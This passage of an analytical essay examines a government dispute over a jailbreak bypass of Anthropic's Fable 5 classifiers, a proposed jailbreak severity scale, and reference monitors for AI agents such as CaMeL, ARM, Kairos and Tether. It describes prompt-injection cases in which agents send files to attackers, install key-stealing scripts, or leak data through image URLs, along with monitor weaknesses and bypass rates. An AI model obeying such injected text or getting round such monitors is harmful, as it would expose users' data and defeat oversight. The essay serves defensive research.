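The government had also consulted the National Security Agency. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that the agency believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. According to Nolan, an official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability level.

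This argument is based on Anthropic's own product design. If Mythos is too dangerous for general release, the safeguards on Fable have to work, and by Anderson's standard a single forbidden access shows that they don't.

But a classifier's failure usually exposes less than an operating system flaw did in Anderson's time, when a single flaw could expose the whole machine. A classifier that misjudges one request releases one answer and still checks the next request. How much restricted capability a bypass exposes depends on how many other requests the same method works on, and the administration published no evidence that this method worked on many.

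### Anthropic's case and the experts' letter

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass was narrow and the flaws it revealed were minor and previously known. The company later reported that Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

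Anthropic also said in the statement that it suspects no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that consistently recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would therefore stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

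Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but many outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures on the first evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and eventually more than 100. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, since other models, including a Chinese one, offered the same capability.

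Most of the letter's signatories probably hadn't seen the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty programme, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and signed the letter. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* quotes her as saying she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the letter also went further than Anthropic did, describing Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Fable's safeguards protect rather little if the letter is right, but matter a great deal if Anthropic is, in which case its defence depends on the bypass having stopped short of the most dangerous abilities.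 Stamos supported that defence when he told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

Testing before the launch gave mixed evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, UK AISI developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

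On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about Amazon's bypass. But the administration still has reason for concern, because a later bypass could reach further, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. Suppose 100 of 10,000 security requests are harmful, and a classifier with no margin catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 200 harmless requests. Adding a margin by making the threshold stricter might catch eight more harmful requests but wrongly flag 1,300 more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

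The margin is also meant to absorb jailbreaks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests inside the margin or some ambiguous ones just beyond it. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. Anthropic considers every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June minor.

The margin works if an attack changes the classifier's judgement only slightly. An attack that makes a clearly harmful request look clearly safe would cross the margin however wide it is. Anderson's monitor needed no margin because its list either permitted an operation or didn't.

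In August, Anthropic narrowed the range of biology questions that Fable 5 blocks. The model had launched with almost all of them blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, and professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remains blocked. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers, which send flagged exchanges to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5's did.

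### What the new classifier fixed

Trump administration officials wanted Anthropic to make Fable 5's guardrails impossible to bypass before releasing the model again. Security experts told WIRED that nobody could do this, according to The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release*. The government eventually accepted much less. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

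The 99% figure applies to one technique and is little evidence about others. Even for that technique, if one attempt in 100 got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says any information released in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The repair may also have done very little to hinder attackers. Fable 5 now sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which, by Anthropic's account, can find the same flaws. If the company was right that the bypass was harmless, the new classifier mainly restored the intended boundary between the products and caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers.

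### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute lasted partly because there was no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale with four criteria, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds it up |
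| Breadth | The method works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

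Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this logic, Amazon's bypass would probably also be CJS-0, provided that Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. That result is reasonable, but one party to the dispute drafted the scale soon after the dispute ended, so it matters who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that developers contest the severity of reported jailbreaks and set their own timetables for repairs. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. CNAS proposes that US government agencies reproduce and assess each jailbreak. Its four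 criteria overlap with Anthropic's but also cover whether a jailbreak works only for a single reply or throughout a long task.

Work on a common standard continued in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the ratings take into account capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

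Developers who use the severity scale and the safety margin expect some forbidden requests to get through. They grade each failure and repair the ones that matter, whereas a reference monitor is supposed to rule such failures out. Real monitors also have bugs, as AppArmor did, and engineers grade them similarly. But an engineer who corrects a faulty file-name check can show that the specific error is gone. Retraining a classifier makes one technique less likely to work, but it may create new false alarms and doesn't show that a variation of the technique will fail. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

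### Raising an attacker's cost

Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect successful ones quickly, rather than to resist every attempt. Quick detection raises the cost of each attack. If a jailbreak cost $50,000 to find and worked for 1,000 attacks, each attack would cost $50. If Anthropic blocked it after ten, each would cost $5,000, and many criminals would do better with another tool. This is why the company began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, despite their objections. Zhang and colleagues report that having Claude assess its own conversations has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

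The cost of breaking a model's safeguards is a more useful measure than whether they can be broken, because cost can be compared across products. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported in July that Fable 5's safeguards held in its tests, while those of two competing models were each broken for under $300.

But the time and money needed to find a jailbreak can fall quickly, especially when software does the searching, and the next user can apply a published method for almost nothing. Deterrence also depends on the attacker's budget. In its August post on biology, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An expense that deters a criminal gang might be trivial for one of those states.

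## Monitors that check actions instead of text

A monitor can check an AI agent's actions more easily than Fable 5's classifiers can check text, because the classifiers have to work out what the text means. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email program or a payment system. It acts by producing a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation and its arguments. For example, a call might name the operation "send file", with the file "budget.xlsx" and the address "dana@example.com" as its arguments.

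A tool call fits Anderson's scheme much better than prose does. The call has a type, and software can look up its target by name. The monitor can check the complete request before anything happens, and refusing the call prevents the effect.

The adversary is also usually a third party rather than the user. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The user is the likely victim and so wants the monitor to work, unlike a person trying to get weapon instructions past a filter.

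### Sending a file, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget to Dana, whose address is in the company directory. Along the way, the agent reads an outsider's email claiming that Dana's address has changed. A monitor could handle the resulting call like this:

1. Software between the model and the tool intercepts the call before the file leaves.
2. The monitor looks up where each argument came from. The user named the file, but the address may come from the directory or from the outsider's email.
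3. It applies the policy, which might require that the recipient's address come from the user or the directory, and that the recipient be cleared to read the file.
4. It allows the call, denies it, or holds it until someone decides.

| Source of the address | Recipient cleared to read the file | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | Yes | Allow |
| Directory | No | Deny |
| Outsider's email | Unknown | Hold or deny |

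Step 2 requires the monitor to keep labels on data as the agent uses it. A value that draws on several sources gets the lowest trust and the highest secrecy among them. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and then repeats the upload command. The monitor allows the first upload and denies the second because the copy has changed the file's label. A fixed list of permitted commands would treat both uploads alike.

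The labels are only as reliable as their sources. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a monitor with a formally verified core, acknowledges that a compromised directory can return the wrong address even while the monitor follows its rule correctly. A monitor also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. When no task rule covers a call, the monitor in *Trident* (2026) sends it to the user, provided the call passes a more basic policy.

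### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text can't change

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, restricts what the agent can plan as well as what it can do. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

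One example plan in the CaMeL paper has three steps: read the messages in a channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, and send Bob a message. A malicious message can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the messages. But it could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which is why CaMeL also needs the policy check.

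Writing the plan in advance also makes it possible to enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, which Schneider showed a monitor watching a single run can't do. Nikolaou and colleagues examine every path through the plan before it starts, so they can reject a plan that might open an incident ticket and never close it.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated office and banking work with and without injections. When Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves with GPT-4.1, it completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Differences in models and settings may explain much of the gap. In Hempel and colleagues' test, nobody was available to approve actions that the policy had blocked.

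### ARM: a proxy in front of the tools

ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor) works with an ordinary agent that decides each step as it goes. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes it as a proxy that passes every tool call through four layers of fixed checks. These cover absolute limits, the origin of the data, constraints derived from each tool's format, and the operator's rules. ARM makes each decision in less than a millisecond, without using a language model.

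Chinaei claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties. ARM provides complete mediation only if the deployer routes every call through the proxy, which Chinaei calls "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee". The claim that ARM is tamper-proof relies on it running in a separate process whose rules the agent can't edit. This is a reasonable defense against the agent, but not against the operator.

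As evidence of verifiability, Chinaei cites the fixed behaviour of each layer and the code's length of about 910 lines of Python. That is short enough to read, but the code is supported by 45 tests rather than a proof, and the trusted computing base also includes the Python system and a graph library.

ARM's main new idea is to treat a refusal as information. If a monitor refuses to let an agent read a protected file, the agent may learn that the file exists and mention this in a later, harmless-looking message. This is a version of Lampson's covert channel. ARM links each refusal to the next call and blocks that call. Chinaei accepts that this will block some harmless calls and miss leaks that come later. As published, the rule also appears to treat the blocked call as a new refusal, so one refusal could block every call that follows.

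ARM blocked all three attacks in Chinaei's tests, and a simpler version blocked none. But Chinaei built the three scenarios by hand to show what ARM adds, and didn't measure how often ARM interferes with ordinary work.

### Kairos: holding an action at the system boundary

A monitor that checks tool calls can inspect the call that starts a script but not what the script then does. Hempel and colleagues avoid this problem by running the whole agent inside a small virtual machine. Their monitor, Kairos, sits at the machine's boundary, where a tool call and a script produce the same kinds of file operations and network requests.

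Kairos can release an action, refuse it or hold it. In one example, an agent reads a web page with instructions to install a script that will run whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so Kairos holds the change in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, Kairos refuses the request under its policy and can discard the script as well. Holding the change applies the edit automaton's ability to delay an action until its consequences are clearer.

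If the agent needs the contents of a web page, Kairos has to decide before sending the request. For an email, it can give the agent a stand-in reply and send the email later.

The policy releases an action if the values that control it, such as the recipient, come from trusted sources and the data is allowed to go to the action's destination. Held actions go to an "oracle", which can be a person or a separate language model. The oracle can't overrule a refusal by the policy. The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

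| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos, with a language model as oracle | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing every held action | Not measurably different from 2.7% | 42.7% |

Hempel and colleagues guarantee confinement but can only measure authorization. Confinement means that nothing leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is entirely hostile. The guarantee assumes that there are no other channels out, the host and monitor are sound, and the company supplying the model isn't helping the attacker.

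The table measures only authorization, meaning whether the monitor releases the right actions. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so there was no real boundary to test, and the researchers fed the calls to Kairos through an adapter. They also assume that the agent doesn't disguise values to hide where they came from. A separate benchmark with a weaker agent used an automated attacker that rewrote its injections in response to failures. In that test, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

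### Seven assumptions behind a proof

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) presents machine-checked proofs about agents that, like CaMeL, fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any two values of the user's private data that they couldn't also distinguish using the reference agent.

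Under this definition, a calendar assistant can be secure even if it shares its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting, because it is designed to disclose them. It is insecure if an injection also makes it send a password reset code, because no genuine meeting request would have revealed the code.

The main theorem concerns a "fence". When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. Dongol proves that every plan is then relatively secure, whatever instructions the model follows, against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

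A fence would stop an agent from replying to an email it has just read. Dongol also points out that a monitor is trivially secure if it denies every call, so developers have to test separately whether the agent still finishes its tasks.

The theorems apply only if the deployed system meets seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan | The model can skip or change a step |
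| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The agent has a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | A page enters the context before the fence takes effect |
| Silent denials | The attacker sees no effect of a refused call | An error message or log reveals the refusal |
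| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content | The agent's memory carries old text into the new session |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to trusted sources | A "trusted" calendar accepts outsiders' invitations |

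CaMeL's interpreter is designed to provide trusted execution. The theorems don't cover agents that choose each call as they go, such as those that ARM and Kairos protect, but their assumptions are a useful checklist for these agents too. Of the two, Kairos has the stronger case for complete mediation, because its coverage doesn't depend on which tools the agent declares. All three designs need trusted channels, because each relies on someone to specify which sources to trust.

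AgentDojo's software checks every call and read, so Dongol considers two of the assumptions, complete mediation and mediated reads, satisfied there. A good score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence about an agent with an uncontrolled browser.

### When the message is free text

An action monitor loses much of its advantage when the message it checks is written in ordinary language. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) make this objection in *Confused ChatGPT*, a study of ChatGPT apps, which are third-party programs that can share one conversation. They consider an ideal design in which each app has an isolated context and a mediator checks whatever the app returns.

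An operating system can check a structured message by its type, sender and permissions, without interpreting its contents. But a hotel app might return a sentence such as "Here are hotels in Osaka", perhaps with a remark that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. That remark could be a helpful note or an attempt to steer the assistant, and no fixed rule can reliably distinguish the two. Using a language model to distinguish them would again make the monitor a fallible classifier, and the model would have to read the remark, which might influence its decision.

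*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) reports this weakness in systems where several CaMeL agents work together. In its test, one agent put text from a database into an English instruction to another. The text lost its "untrusted" label in the process, so the second agent's planner treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. An injection in the database then caused the second agent to send job applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent followed its own rules.

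Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the receiving planner never sees the data. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the two channels. Usefulness fell modestly for the strongest models. Free text can therefore pass between agents fairly safely if the software treats it as data it does not interpret, much as an operating system does, but it becomes dangerous when a component with authority to act interprets it.

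### Keeping language models out of the decision

One reply to the objection is to let only fixed rules decide and accept a less useful agent. In the Kairos results, refusing every held action halved the number of harmless tasks completed. Using a language model as the oracle recovered those tasks, but some adaptive attacks still succeeded. Those attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

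Asking the user avoids this mistake, but the approval has to be specific. Dongol shows that if a user approves "one email" instead of an exact message, an injected call can use that approval to send a different one.

Tether, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, is the strongest evidence for fixed rules. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the system, traces what the command does, and keeps the changes only if a 24-rule policy allows them. Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove that the policy satisfies seven safety properties for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network.

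In tests on recorded coding sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could fully trace and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless sessions. Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with a false alarm rate of 9.7%. Giving Auto Mode the written policy lowered its false alarm rate to 3.5% and the share of attacks it caught to 89.2%.

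Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate could be a burden because attacks are rare. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 sessions would produce 100 correct blocks and about 4,700 mistaken ones.

The Lean proofs cover the policy but not the software that infers what a command did, and that software had gaps. An AI agent told to get past an early version succeeded in 40% of attempts. After two rounds of fixes, it succeeded in none. Each failure had a specific cause that the developers could remove.

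### Harm without a forbidden action

Some attacks break no rule about where data may go. An agent asked to edit a program can put malicious code in a file it is allowed to change. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the sessions in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other require checking the content itself, which no formal monitor can do.

A permitted call can also carry a wrong value. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a maintenance agent that reports three cycles of remaining life for a healthy machine. The agent is allowed to use the tool, and the value may come from an approved source, but acting on it would be expensive. Their monitor adds a rule from physics that a machine's remaining life never increases, and that it decreases by at most one cycle with each cycle. Few office tasks have a similar law that a monitor could use to check values.

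In Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), an agent's task is to pay emailed invoices as written. The agent fails the security test if it follows an instruction in the invoice to make a second payment, but passes if it follows one to change the payee. An attacker who can write the invoice could already have entered their own name as payee, so the weakness is in the task's reliance on the invoice.

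An agent's text can also cause an action without a tool call. The same paper discusses EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the assistant put private data in the URL of an image in its answer. The user's software then sent the data out by fetching the image. A monitor for such a system has to cover the program that displays the answer as well as the agent's tools.

But if a user asks how to make a nerve agent and reads the reply, the agent makes no call that a monitor could intercept. Hempel and colleagues explicitly exclude harm caused by the response text alone. Kairos could control every file and network connection the agent uses and still deliver the answer, because replies are meant to reach the user.
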